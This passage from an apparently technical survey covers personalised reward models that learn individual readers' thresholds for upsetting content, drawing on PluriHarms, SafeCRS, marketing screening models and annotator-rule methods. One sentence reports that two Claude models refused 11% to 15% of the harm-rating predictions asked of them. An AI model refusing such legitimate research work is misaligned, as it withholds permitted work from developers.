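But the encoder can only find a threshold that the person's comparisons reveal. Suppose a user has accepted a story at 0.4 and refused an equally good one at 0.7. Their threshold could be anywhere in between. If the model uses the average of the possible codes, as the SynthesizeMe version does in testing, it may place a sharp drop at 0.55, which would be wrong for a user whose threshold is 0.45. If it instead averages the reward over the possible codes, the drop becomes a slope from 0.4 to 0.7. Poddar and colleagues use the uncertainty in the code to choose which comparison to ask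 for next. In this example, asking about a story at 0.55 would help most.

They also found that the scale of the learned rewards can vary greatly between users, which makes it harder to train one system for all of them. They address this by keeping the rewards within bounds, which also limits how far the reward can drop at a threshold.

Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10–25% over existing methods in language experiments with users who had conflicting preferences. Gains for real users have been smaller. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on people from PRISM who were not in the training data. Their own method matches each of a person's comparisons to the nearest entry in a shared list of codes. LoRe is a version of the reward-feature design.

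| Method | Accuracy, 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no personalisation | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| LoRe | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| VPL | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| EpiPersona | 60.2% | 58.5% |

The margins of error are between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so VPL's lead over the ordinary model could be chance. LoRe did worse than no personalisation. PRISM is a hard test because raters sometimes contradict themselves, which limits how well any model can predict them. Average accuracy could also hide a benefit for people with thresholds, since few ordinary pairs have one response on each side of a threshold.

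### How diverse the training raters must be

A shared set of features is useful only if the right ones can be learned from the training data. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies when this happens for rewards that are weighted sums of shared features. It measures regret, the difference in reward between a user's best response and the one the system chooses. The central condition is that users' weights must be diverse enough to expose any feature error that would change someone's best response.

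If this condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting the rewards and acting on them has bounded total regret, however long it runs. With previously collected data, the number of comparisons needed for an average regret of at most ε grows as log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in ε requires the same number of extra comparisons. If the condition fails, total regret for a broad class of learners grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

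A sufficient condition is easier to check. If the users' weight vectors span every feature dimension, every error in the features is visible to at least one user. With ten features, this requires at least ten people with linearly independent weight vectors, so a thousand raters with the same tastes would not be enough.

For example, suppose there is one feature for gore and one for slurs, and every rater penalises both equally. If training makes the gore feature too small and the slur feature too large by the same amount, the two errors cancel in every rater's score, but they would affect the score of a new user who objects only to gore. Kang's theorems don't cover new users because they concern a fixed, finite set of users. They also assume that scores vary continuously with the response and that each user's best response leads by a minimum margin. Kang tested them only in simulations.

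With step features, diversity also means having raters with thresholds in different places. If nobody in the training data has a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, the comparisons provide little training signal for a feature that jumps there. A new user whose threshold is 0.8 may then get a cutoff at 0.7 or 0.9.

Barreto and colleagues reach a related conclusion about how many raters a developer needs. They bound the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the population. Adding comparisons from the same raters never brings the bound to zero, but adding raters shrinks it in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of raters. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater. One comparison per rater can't locate anyone's threshold, though, so a developer needs many raters and several comparisons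 from each.

### Examples and written profiles

The simplest way to personalise a reward model is to put a person's past judgments into a language model's prompt and ask it to predict the next one. The prompt can instead contain a profile written by the person or by a language model that has summarised their judgments. A profile can state a threshold directly, though the model then has to interpret words such as "torture".

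In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, two older language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, predicted the simulated users' choices no better than chance, even when given ten examples. But those users had random combinations of tastes, such as liking adverbs and disliking long responses. Real people's tastes may be easier to predict from a few examples, because language models are trained on a lot of text by people with similar tastes.

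The gains on PRISM were small too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a language model acting as judge predicted 56.3% of people's choices when it had no personal information about them. Adding five relevant examples of the person's past choices raised this to 56.5%, and adding a profile written by the SynthesizeMe method raised it to 57.2%. Both gains are within the margin of error.

### PluriHarms

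*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), the dataset discussed earlier for its contradictory harm ratings, shows individual differences more clearly because every rater judged every prompt. Li, Mire and colleagues designed it to contain many borderline cases. They began with 5,692 prompts from an AI safety benchmark and asked a language model to write 11 versions of each, from completely benign (0) to clearly harmful (1), which gave 62,612 prompts.

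Other models labelled each prompt with the harmful actions and effects it might involve and the human values at stake. A search algorithm then selected 150 prompts that covered these categories broadly and were concentrated in the middle of the harm scale. The targets were 64% of prompts between 0.4 and 0.6, and 1% at each extreme. At most two prompts could come from the same original, so the dataset doesn't show how a person reacts as a single request becomes steadily more harmful.

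A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be if an AI assistant gave a helpful answer. Eight others failed attention checks. Average ratings rose with the intended harm levels (rank correlation 0.59), and people disagreed most about prompts at levels from 0.4 to 0.8.

Li and colleagues then tested what predicted the ratings. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation. Raters gave higher ratings to prompts about immediate, tangible dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, than to prompts about psychological or social harm. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% with combinations of traits included. People gave higher ratings if they had experienced more online abuse or used social media more often, and men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

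Some traits mattered more for certain prompts. For example, raters' politics affected how strongly they reacted to possible harm to children. These combinations of traits and prompt features helped predict disagreement, but each had a small effect. A person's demographic group is therefore weak evidence of where their threshold lies.

To test personalisation, Li and colleagues gave language models one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked them to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.2 is 20 points on the raters' scale.

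| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Mean error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.263 |
| Average ratings of 100 prompts | 0.254 |
| Profile written from the person's own ratings | 0.233 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 0.196 |

The person's own ratings were much more useful than the average ratings. They were also more useful than a profile based on the same ratings, perhaps because a general statement such as "values privacy" leaves out the person's threshold. Choosing examples with prompts similar to the one being predicted helped when there were only 10 or 20 examples, but made no difference with 50.

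Claude Opus 4 refused to make 15% of the predictions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11%, which is a problem for developers who need a reward model for sensitive content.

Newer models have lower errors. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 0.171 for GLM-5.3 and 0.168 for Kimi-K3 when the models are given a person's own ratings. It also calculates that no method giving one score per prompt could have an error below 0.206 on this test, even with everyone's answers available in advance. Both models are well below that limit, so they must be predicting real differences between people.

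Shi and colleagues' own model, SubJudge, reached 0.166 when its input included a person's demographic profile but none of their ratings. They trained it on other language models' judgments of who would find a prompt more harmful, or which of two prompts one person would find worse. The result is surprising because traits explained so little of the variation in Li and colleagues' analysis, though those regressions may have missed complicated combinations of traits. The test used new prompts but the same 100 people, so it doesn't show how well SubJudge would predict a new person's harm ratings.

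Some of the benefit from seeing a person's ratings probably comes from learning how that person uses the scale, not what they would refuse.

Even a model that has learned more than this can have a low mean error without finding anyone's threshold. Suppose that prompts are spread evenly over the severity scale, and a rater gives 0 to everything below 0.5 and 100 to everything above it. Three very different models would all have a mean error of 0.2:

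| Model's prediction | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 below a severity of 0.5, and 80 above it | In the right place |
| 0 below a severity of 0.7, and 100 above it | In the wrong place |
| A steady rise from 0 at a severity of 0.1 to 100 at 0.9 | None |

The first model identifies exactly what this rater objects to but understates how strongly. The second would score stories at 0.6 as completely harmless. A developer can't tell from PluriHarms' published averages which of these a model resembles.

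## Writing thresholds into the model as cutoffs and vetoes

A personalised model with a few shared features blurs a person's threshold because it has to approximate the sharp drop in their score by combining curves that everyone shares. A developer can avoid this by giving the model a parameter τᵢ for each person and lowering the score when severity exceeds τᵢ. Researchers in marketing and transport planning fitted models like this long before developers used reward models for language models. Their results bear on whether to treat a limit as a veto or as a soft cutoff.

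### Screening first, then choosing

Gilbride and Allenby (2004), in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, model a shopper who decides in two stages. The shopper first discards every option that fails a personal screen, however good it is otherwise, then weighs the strengths and weaknesses of those that remain. The screen can be conjunctive (the option must pass every cutoff), disjunctive (passing one is enough) or compensatory (its overall value must be high enough).

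For a reader with a veto who is comparing two stories, a conjunctive screen gives four cases:

| Stories within the reader's limit | Chance that the reader picks y over y′ |
|---|---|
| Both | σ(q(y) − q(y′)) |
| Only y | 100% |
| Only y′ | 0% |
| Neither | The reader refuses both |

The last case requires letting people refuse every option. In the camera study that Gilbride and Allenby drew their data from, people saw six cameras at a time and could also choose none. The cameras varied on seven features, and 92% of participants used at least one feature to screen out cameras.

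The camera study's 92% figure is good evidence that hard cutoffs are common in choices, but weak evidence about how many people have vetoes on upsetting content. Hauser, Ding and Gaskin (2009), in *Non-Compensatory (and Compensatory) Models of Consideration-Set Decisions*, review more than a hundred articles on screening and explain it mainly as a way to save effort. In one study of cars, 87% of participants took less than eight seconds per vehicle. People screen more when they face many options, many features or a deadline. A shopper who skips every camera below a certain resolution might still be happy to receive one as a present, but a reader who avoids torture scenes would not want a story full of them.

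*Should Optimal Designers Worry About Consideration?* (2015) writes the two stages as one formula. If C is a set of options that could survive the screen, then

P(y) = Σ_C P(C) · P(y | C).

For each possible surviving set, the formula multiplies the chance of that set by the chance of picking y from it, then adds up the results. In the running example, suppose readers see all four stories at once and pick from their surviving set with probability proportional to e^q. The minority considers only y1 and y2, and picks y2 73% of the time. The majority considers all four and picks y2 9% of the time. Since the minority is a tenth of the population, y2 gets 15% of all choices.

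With n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible non-empty sets, which is more than a million for 20 stories. Marketing researchers have to work around this large number. A shared severity scale rules out most of the sets, because a reader who accepts a story also accepts every milder one. For 20 stories and one kind of content, that leaves only 21 sets, including the empty one.

### Estimating many people's cutoffs together

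Gilbride and Allenby did not ask people which cameras they had ruled out. They inferred the screen and the trade-offs together from the final choices, using a hierarchical Bayesian model. "Hierarchical" means that the model has a cutoff for each person and also a distribution that describes how cutoffs vary across people. Applied to readers of horror stories, an estimation of this kind would go as follows:

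1. Start with a guess at every reader's cutoff. This determines which stories each reader was really choosing between, so the developer can estimate how readers value quality among those stories.
2. Draw a new cutoff for each reader. Cutoffs that explain the reader's choices well are more likely, and so are cutoffs that are common in the population.
3. Update the population distribution to fit the new cutoffs.
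4. Repeat many times and keep the draws, which give a range of plausible cutoffs for each reader.

The population distribution helps most when a reader has made few choices. The reader in the earlier example accepted a story at severity 0.4 and refused one at 0.7, which suggested a threshold of 0.55. If thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7 are twice as common among other readers as thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, the best guess rises to 0.60.

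Inferring a new reader's threshold from other readers can also work against minorities. If 90% of readers have no threshold, and a new reader has compared only mild stories, the model estimates a 90% chance that this reader has none. A system that acts on the most likely value will show a graphic story to everyone in the minority who has not yet had a chance to refuse one. Keeping the whole range of plausible cutoffs avoids this, because the system can account for the remaining 10% risk and ask the reader first.

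Some models predict a person's cutoffs from background information. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) describes one by Cantillo and Ortúzar in which the cutoffs depend on socioeconomic variables. In the PluriHarms data, personal traits explained only 2% of the variation in harm ratings, so for sensitive content, background information would probably add little once the model has a few answers from the person.

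### Limits that people break

A developer could ask people for their limits instead of inferring them. Market researchers tried this early on, with surveys that let people mark features as unacceptable. According to Hauser and colleagues, the results were mixed, because the same people then chose products with those features.

Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, treats stated cutoffs as soft. In his model, a person can choose an option that violates a cutoff, but the violation lowers the option's utility. If the penalties are zero, the model reduces to ordinary trade-offs, and if they are very large, it behaves like a strict screen, which rules out any option that violates a cutoff. The model fitted choices from an experiment better than a two-stage model with a strict screen. Swait compared the models on the same choices he had fitted them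 to, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new choices would be. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* notes that other researchers have allowed for people who ignore some of their stated cutoffs.

Better questions can make stated limits more reliable. Hauser and colleagues describe a study in which participants wrote an email to a friend who would buy a mobile phone for them, knowing that what they wrote could affect a prize. One participant set a budget of about $2,000, ruled out pink and asked for a camera of at least one megapixel. Three weeks later, the rules in these emails predicted which phones people would consider about as well as rules inferred from their earlier choices. This is encouraging for developers who want to let users describe their limits in words, because a request to an AI system is a lot like such an email.

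The strict veto model fails badly when someone breaks their own limit. Suppose a reader with a limit at 0.5 compares 20 pairs of equally good stories, where each pair has one story below the limit and one above it, and picks the milder story 19 times. With the limit at 0.5, the strict model gives the one exception a probability of zero, so fitting the model to these choices places the limit above the severity of the story picked that time. A developer can fix this by using a soft cutoff with λ = log 19, or about 2.9, or by keeping the veto and adding a 5% chance of a mistake.

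As with the inattentive rater earlier, comparisons of equally good stories can't distinguish these two explanations. But if the story past the limit is three points better, the soft cutoff predicts that the reader will pick it 51% of the time, while the veto with mistakes still predicts 5%. A developer should therefore look at where the exceptions occur. They suggest a soft cutoff if they cluster where the forbidden story is excellent, and a veto with mistakes if they are spread evenly.

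It makes sense to use a soft cutoff when predicting people's choices, but to enforce a user's stated limit as a veto when choosing what to write, and let the user lift it. This applies even if the soft cutoff is correct, because a shopper who breaks a stated limit has seen the product and decided it is worth it, while a reader who asks for a horror story hasn't seen the story when the system decides what to include. The reader can close the page only after reading the sentence they wanted to avoid. For properties such as length or formality, where an unwanted response does little damage, a soft cutoff is enough for both purposes.

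### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

Models without any screen often predict choices just as well. A weighted sum can produce the same choices as a screen if one weight is large enough. With four yes/no features weighted 8, 4, 2 and 1, an option that lacks the first feature always loses to one that has it, because the other three weights add up to only 7. Hauser and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are hard to beat on predictive measures, even when people screen.

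But two models can predict equally well and still lead to opposite recommendations. In a study of GPS devices from the same review, the average participant valued the Magellan brand more than Garmin, so a weighted sum implied that a product would sell better as a Magellan. In a model with screening rules, 88% of people ignored brand when deciding which devices to look at, and 82% of the other 12% wanted Garmin. So according to this model, switching to Magellan would lose sales.

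*Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) fits two models to cell samples from 569 patients with breast lumps. One is a logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, and the other diagnoses cancer if a sample meets at least two criteria, each with an estimated probability of being met. Both fit the data about equally well, with log-likelihoods of −83.8 and −84.4. But for a sample with low values on two important characteristics and high values on the other five, the regression gives a 0.2% chance of malignancy, whereas the second model's estimates imply about 54%. (The paper gives more than 61% because it adds two of the probabilities together.) The dataset contained no such samples, so it couldn't show which model was right.

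A reward model has the same problem with excellent stories just past someone's threshold. If the training data contain few of them, a weighted sum and a veto may fit the data equally well. A reward model that uses the weighted sum scores these stories highly, so training a language model on its scores pushes the language model towards writing them.

### Making a cutoff trainable

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter according to how much a tiny change would reduce the loss. With a sudden step at τ, moving τ from 0.70 to 0.69 has no effect on the loss unless some story's severity lies between the two values. The gradient is therefore almost always zero and doesn't indicate which way to move τ.

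The solution is the logistic curve that described gradual distaste earlier, now with a width wᵢ in place of the steepness k:

rᵢ(y) = q(y) − λᵢ · σ((s(y) − τᵢ) / wᵢ).

Training can adjust both the position τᵢ and the width wᵢ, and a smaller width gives a steeper drop.

Suppose that λ = 6, the current estimate of a reader's threshold, τ, is 0.7, and the reader rejects a story with severity 0.6 in favour of an equally good one with severity 0.2. The true threshold is probably below 0.7, so training should reduce τ. With a width of 0.1, the loss falls at a rate of about 2.0 per unit of severity as τ decreases. With a width of 0.01, the rate is only 0.014, because the story at 0.6 lies on the flat part of the curve. A developer can start with a wide curve so that stories far from the estimated threshold can still change it, then narrow the curve to make the drop sharp.

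The curve shifts with τᵢ, so the limit on weighted sums of shared features doesn't apply. When each person gives only a few answers, it is safer to estimate a separate τᵢ for each person but share the width and the penalty across people. The width is hard to interpret anyway, because both gradual distaste and errors in judging severity widen the curve.

All of this depends on measuring severity accurately. Suppose the model's severity estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 around the true value, and a reader has a veto at 0.5. A story at 0.52 will pass the filter 34% of the time. Filtering at 0.4 instead cuts this to 0.8%, but the reader loses most of the stories between 0.4 and 0.5, which they would have enjoyed. Improving the severity model helps every reader, so it may be worth more than further work on individual thresholds.

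### Rules built from concepts

A single severity scale can't represent a rater who objects to a combination of things. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) train annotator policy models, which learn such limits as readable rules and predict whether a rater will call a text safe or unsafe.

The first step detects which of 483 concepts occur in a text. To build the list, the researchers asked GPT-4o to pick out safety-relevant words and phrases from an existing dataset, then merged similar ones, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, marks the concepts closest to each text, about ten on average. The concepts record only what is present, and the rater's own rule determines whether a mention of a weapon makes the text unsafe.

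The second step learns that rule from the rater's labels. In one version, the rule is a list of conditions, and a text counts as unsafe if any of them holds. Each condition is a veto because nothing else in the text can compensate for it. A condition can be a single concept or several that must occur together. When GPT-4o acted as the rater, the learned conditions included "weaponry", "evasion techniques", and the combination of "substances" and "harm". In the other version, every concept has a weight of zero or more, and a text is unsafe when the total weight of its concepts reaches a threshold, so several minor concerns can have the same effect as one serious one.

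On new texts, the any-condition rules matched the rater's label 71% to 91% of the time. The raters were five language models and the combined labels from two datasets, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts individual people. Accuracy also overstates how well the rules detect objections, since they identified between 47% and 88% of the texts that the rater had called unsafe. In the worst case, the rule for a small Qwen model was 73% accurate but missed more than half of the texts the model had called unsafe.

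The researchers also tested whether the method recovers limits they had set themselves. They told GPT-4o to label texts as someone who considers weapons acceptable, and then as someone who considers drugs acceptable. The rules learned from the first set of labels had no conditions about weapons, and those learned from the second had none about drugs.

Oesterling and colleagues then compared the rules of individual human raters in DICES with rules learned from the expert labels. Some raters had judged the user's side of the conversation as well as the chatbot's. Others had real objections that the instructions didn't settle. Some of them thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, and some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. A developer should correct the first group's labels, but would lose information by correcting the others.

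They also learned a set of rules from each demographic group's majority labels and compared it with the rules learned from the overall majority labels. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A model trained on the overall majority labels would never learn these objections. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and moved on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

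This is useful evidence that majority votes remove consistent objections as well as noise, but it understates the loss for individuals, because taking the majority within each group also removes minorities inside the group. With only 350 conversations, some of the rules may also reflect chance patterns in the dataset.

The biggest weakness for graded thresholds is that each concept is either present or absent. A reader who accepts a little blood but refuses a lot can't express that with a single "blood" concept. A developer could add concepts for levels, such as "gore severity above 0.3" and "gore severity above 0.5", and the any-condition rule would then contain a personal cutoff.

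### Objectives in strict order

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) describes another way to keep high quality from making up for a violation. The method learns several reward functions ranked by priority. The second matters only if two options are nearly equal on the first, and the third only if they are nearly equal on the first two. For a reader with a threshold, the first reward could be 1 for a story within the limit and 0 for a story past it, and the second could be quality.

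The method also learns how large a difference in each reward must be before it counts, using a logistic curve with an adjustable position. When it was fitted to data on US liver transplants from 2019, the patient's need came first. A difference in need of more than about 65 days of expected survival was almost impossible to offset, however much longer the other patient would live with the new liver. A single reward function fitted to the same data implied that a big enough benefit could always outweigh need. The researchers consider the first result more consistent with practice, because hospitals offer livers to the sickest patients first.

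An ordered reward doesn't fully work as a veto. If both stories are past the limit, they tie on the first reward, and the model recommends the better-written one even though the reader would refuse it. To reject both, the model also needs a "neither" option. The liver model describes one allocation system, and a developer would have to add personal cutoffs to it.

### SafeCRS

The most complete attempt to build personal vetoes into a trained language model is *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to recommend films and games in conversation while avoiding content the user is sensitive to.

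They first grouped the warnings on Does the Dog Die into 20 sensitivity traits, such as aversion to gore, fear of needles, recovery from addiction and sensitivity to pregnancy loss. Each trait has a list of triggers, which are specific warnings that the user would want to avoid. It also has weights for the five categories of IMDb's parents' guide, which rates sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes as none, mild, moderate or severe (0 to 3). The risk of film m for a user with trait t is

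risk(m, t) = max( Σ_d w_d(t)·s_d(m) / (3·Σ_d w_d(t)), trigger(m, t) ),

where s_d is the film's rating in category d, w_d is the trait's weight for that category, and the trigger is 1 if any of the listed warnings applies and 0 otherwise. A film breaks the user's limit if its risk is at least 0.66, which roughly corresponds to "moderate".

For aversion to gore, the weights are 1 for violence and 0.3 for frightening scenes. A film with mild ratings in both has a weighted risk of (1 + 0.3)/(3 × 1.3) = 0.33, so it passes. If users of Does the Dog Die report an amputation in the film, the risk becomes 1, because the model takes the maximum of the weighted score and the trigger score. Some traits rely only on triggers. For example, IMDb has no category for harm to animals, so all five weights for that trait are zero.

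The formula personalises the kinds of content a user avoids, but not how much of it they tolerate. Everyone with an aversion to gore gets the same cutoff of 0.66. For games, the formula is also weaker than a veto. It multiplies the trigger by a number that depends on the age rating, from 0.2 for "Everyone" to 1 for "Adults Only". A violent game rated "Teen" gets 0.6, which is below the cutoff, so it counts as safe even for a user who asks for no violence at all.

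#### Training and results

In the first of two training stages, the researchers took lists of recommendations from GPT-4o, removed the titles that broke the user's limit, and trained smaller models to name the sensitivity, explain the removals and give the shortened list. The second stage used reinforcement learning. It rewarded the models for recommending titles that Reddit users had suggested in the original conversation and for listing exactly ten titles. It penalized them for titles that broke the user's limit, with a larger penalty for titles near the top of the list.

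Matches with the Reddit suggestions are rare, so the other rewards could outweigh them in a plain sum. The researchers therefore normalised each reward separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before taking a weighted sum. If 2% of recommendations are matches that earn 1 point each, and 20% break a limit and lose 1 point each, then after normalisation a match adds 7.1 and a violation subtracts 2.5. The penalty for each violation grows as violations become rarer, and would be about 10 if only 1% of recommendations broke a limit.

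This is still a soft cutoff, because a match can make up for a violation. The balance depends on the weights, which the paper reports inconsistently. Its test of different settings gives the default weight for safety as 1.0, but its training details give 0.1 for safety and 30 for matches.

The table shows the share of the top five recommendations that broke the user's limit, and the share of the Reddit suggestions that appeared in the top ten.

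| Model | Films breaking the limit | Film suggestions found | Games breaking the limit | Game suggestions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 11.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| SafeCRS, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 29.1% |
| SafeCRS, Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 9.5% | 2.3% | 30.0% |

For films, the trained Llama model broke limits 96.5% less often than GPT-5.2 but found somewhat fewer of the suggestions. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, learning from the filtered lists, which cut the Llama model's rate of breaking the limit from 21.8% to 2.2%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to 1.2% and slightly raised the share of suggestions found, so on this test, obeying the limits didn't have to make the recommendations worse. For games, the large gain in suggestions found came mostly from learning which titles were in the catalogue.

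The comparison favours the trained models, because they learned from the same database used to grade them and the GPT models had no safety mechanism. A harder test would let GPT-5.2 look up each film and drop the ones that break the limit. The violation rates also seem to leave out films missing from the database, although Hao and colleagues say they treat such films as unsafe. For the Qwen3-8B model, 4.8% of the top ten films were missing, but the reported violation rate for the top ten was only 0.2%.

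The bigger weakness is that the sensitivities didn't come from the users. The researchers had a language model assign each user one trait from the list based on their Reddit conversation, then added a sentence about that trait to the user's request. One user had just watched *Manchester by the Sea* and wanted more films that prompt reflection on life. The model assigned this person a sensitivity to portrayals of mental health, so the edited request began by asking for positive ones, although the user had mentioned no such sensitivity. For some of the training data, the model even selected the trait that a list of recommended films was most likely to violate. The results therefore show that a small model can learn to obey a limit written in the request, which is valuable, but they don't show that it can discover the limits of real people.

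### Wrongly inferred limits

If a system infers people's limits, they don't have to list their fears. Someone who has lost a child, for example, may not want to explain that to a film recommender. But when a sensitivity is rare, even a good system is often wrong about the users it flags. Suppose 5% of users have a sensitivity, and a system detects it in 90% of them but also wrongly assigns it to 5% of everyone else. Only about 49% of the users it flags have the sensitivity.

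Whether the system should act on such a guess depends on how bad each mistake would be. In the running example, a reader without a threshold loses 2 points by getting y2 instead of y4. A reader with a soft cutoff at 0.5 and λ = 6 gains 4 points from the same change. Restricting the reader is better on average if the chance that they have the cutoff is more than one in three. If we represent a veto by a utility of −100, a 2% chance is enough. A cautious system would then restrict nearly everybody, so it is usually better to ask. A reader can answer "Would you like me to keep the gore mild?" in a second, and the system no longer has to guess.

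In the SafeCRS results, making the limits stricter by lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.50 reduced the share of film suggestions found only slightly, from 11.3% to 10.8%. That is an average over many films and users, and some users can lose much more. If the system wrongly records an aversion to gore for someone who loves horror, that person loses most of the films they wanted and may never learn why.

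Personal limits are also sensitive data. A profile with traits for self-harm, addiction and sexual violence could reveal a medical history or a crime to anyone who obtains it, and a wrong entry could be just as damaging. SafeCRS models state the detected sensitivity before their recommendations, which helps users correct it but also exposes it to anyone looking at the screen. A developer can store the limit without the reason ("no needles" instead of "phobia of needles"), or delete it when the conversation ends. Deleting it protects privacy but makes people repeat painful requests, so users should be able to choose whether it is kept.

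### May users loosen shared limits?

Most AI systems also have limits that apply to everyone. A developer has to decide whether personal settings can only add to these limits or can also relax them. Oesterling and colleagues use rules that can only raise how unsafe a text is rated. They suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that the system flags anything that any group objects to.

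There are good reasons to let personal settings add restrictions to the shared limits but not remove them. Some shared limits protect other people, and a user's high tolerance for instructions on making explosives doesn't make those instructions less dangerous to others. A system also can't be sure who is typing, so a child could claim to be an adult with no limits. And if personal settings can only add restrictions, a wrongly inferred trait may make the output duller, but it can't lead to output that the shared limits forbid.

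The counterargument is that the shared limit also comes from particular people. In DICES, experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd's majority did not, and a user who agreed with the crowd would have no remedy. Combining every group's objections makes this worse. If ten groups' thresholds are drawn uniformly at random from a severity scale of 0 to 1, the strictest is 0.09 on average. Applying all ten limits to everyone would leave almost no horror stories. Oesterling and colleagues' proposal protects minorities who object but not those who are more tolerant than most.

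In the earlier example with evenly spread thresholds, quality is q = 4s, the penalty is λ = 6, and the shared limit is 0.5. Each reader gets a story at the highest severity the rules allow.

| Rule | Average utility | Readers with thresholds below 0.5 | Readers with thresholds above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limit only | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| Users may add limits | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Users may add and loosen limits | 2 | 1 | 3 |

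Letting people add limits provides five sixths of the possible improvement, all of it for readers whom the shared limit had failed to protect. Loosening the shared limit for tolerant readers then helps them without harming the others, provided that the system has everyone's threshold right. If it classifies a strict reader as tolerant, that reader gets a story that exceeds their limit.

Much of the disagreement goes away if developers separate limits by whom they protect. A user's preferences are a poor reason to relax a limit that protects third parties. For gore in fiction, where the reader is the main person affected, an adult should be able to tighten or loosen the limit. A hint in the conversation may be enough to tighten such a limit temporarily, but loosening it should require the user to ask.

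## Testing whether minority thresholds survived training

Developers have to check that any kind of reward model learned people's limits correctly. They usually measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response the rater chose. Accuracy can be high even when the model's scores don't reflect a minority's thresholds at all.

Suppose a reward model ranks the four horror stories as the majority does, from y4 down to y1. When scored against the minority's preferences, it gets half credit for comparing y3 and y4, because the minority has no preference between them.

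| Pairs | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 and y2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| y3 and y4 | 100% | 50% | 95% |
| Four straddling pairs | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| All six pairs | 100% | 25% | 92.5% |

A model that gave each person their own ranking would score 99.2%, so fixing the failure completely adds only 6.7 points. If the minority were 1% of the population, the fix would add 0.7 points. Reward models trained on real, disputed data often predict only about two thirds of individual choices. At that level, accuracy measured on 1,000 comparisons has a margin of error of about 3 points, which could easily hide the improvement.

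A better test has five steps:

1. Score the model against each person's own held-out labels, never the majority's.
2. Report the results on straddling pairs separately.
3. Rewrite a response in graded steps of severity and plot the reward for each person.
4. Count both violations of people's limits and needless restrictions.
5. Repeat the checks on the outputs of the language model trained with the reward.

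### Scoring against each person's own labels

If a developer tests against majority votes, the reward model in the example scores 100%, because the vote removes the minority's labels before the test begins. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* how much this can inflate a model's score. They tested a classifier for toxic comments by its ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. It scored 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual raters' usual labels. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label scored only 0.734 against those individual labels, so most of the shortfall came from giving everyone the same answer.

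A rater's usual label is the one they would give most often if they answered the same question many times. Let p be the chance that a single answer differs from it, and r the chance that two answers from the same rater conflict. For yes/no questions,

r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

In one group of heavily disputed comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes p about 18%.

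Because of this inconsistency, even a model that correctly predicted every rater's usual label would match only 82% of single answers about those comments. A developer can correct for this limit if the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' lapses. A model that matches 70% of single answers then matches (0.70 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18), or about 81%, of usual labels.

For a rater with a sharp threshold, the cap depends on how close the item is to that threshold. The figures below are for accept-or-refuse answers from a rater whose errors in judging severity have a standard deviation of 0.05.

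| Distance from the threshold | Two answers conflict | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.025 | 43% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 98% |

Low accuracy suggests a bad model on items a tenth of the scale from a rater's threshold, but not on items right at the threshold, where the rater's own answers are inconsistent. Asking the rater three times and taking the majority answer raises the maximum measurable accuracy at a distance of 0.05 from 84% to 93%, if the rater's errors are independent.

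Few datasets have raters label the same item that many times, so Gordon and colleagues estimate what share of raters would usually give each label. With two possible labels, they subtract p from each label's share, replace negative results with zero and rescale. They checked this on 2,662 cases where a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. The correction moved measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the figure based on raters' most frequent answers, so it removed only part of the noise.

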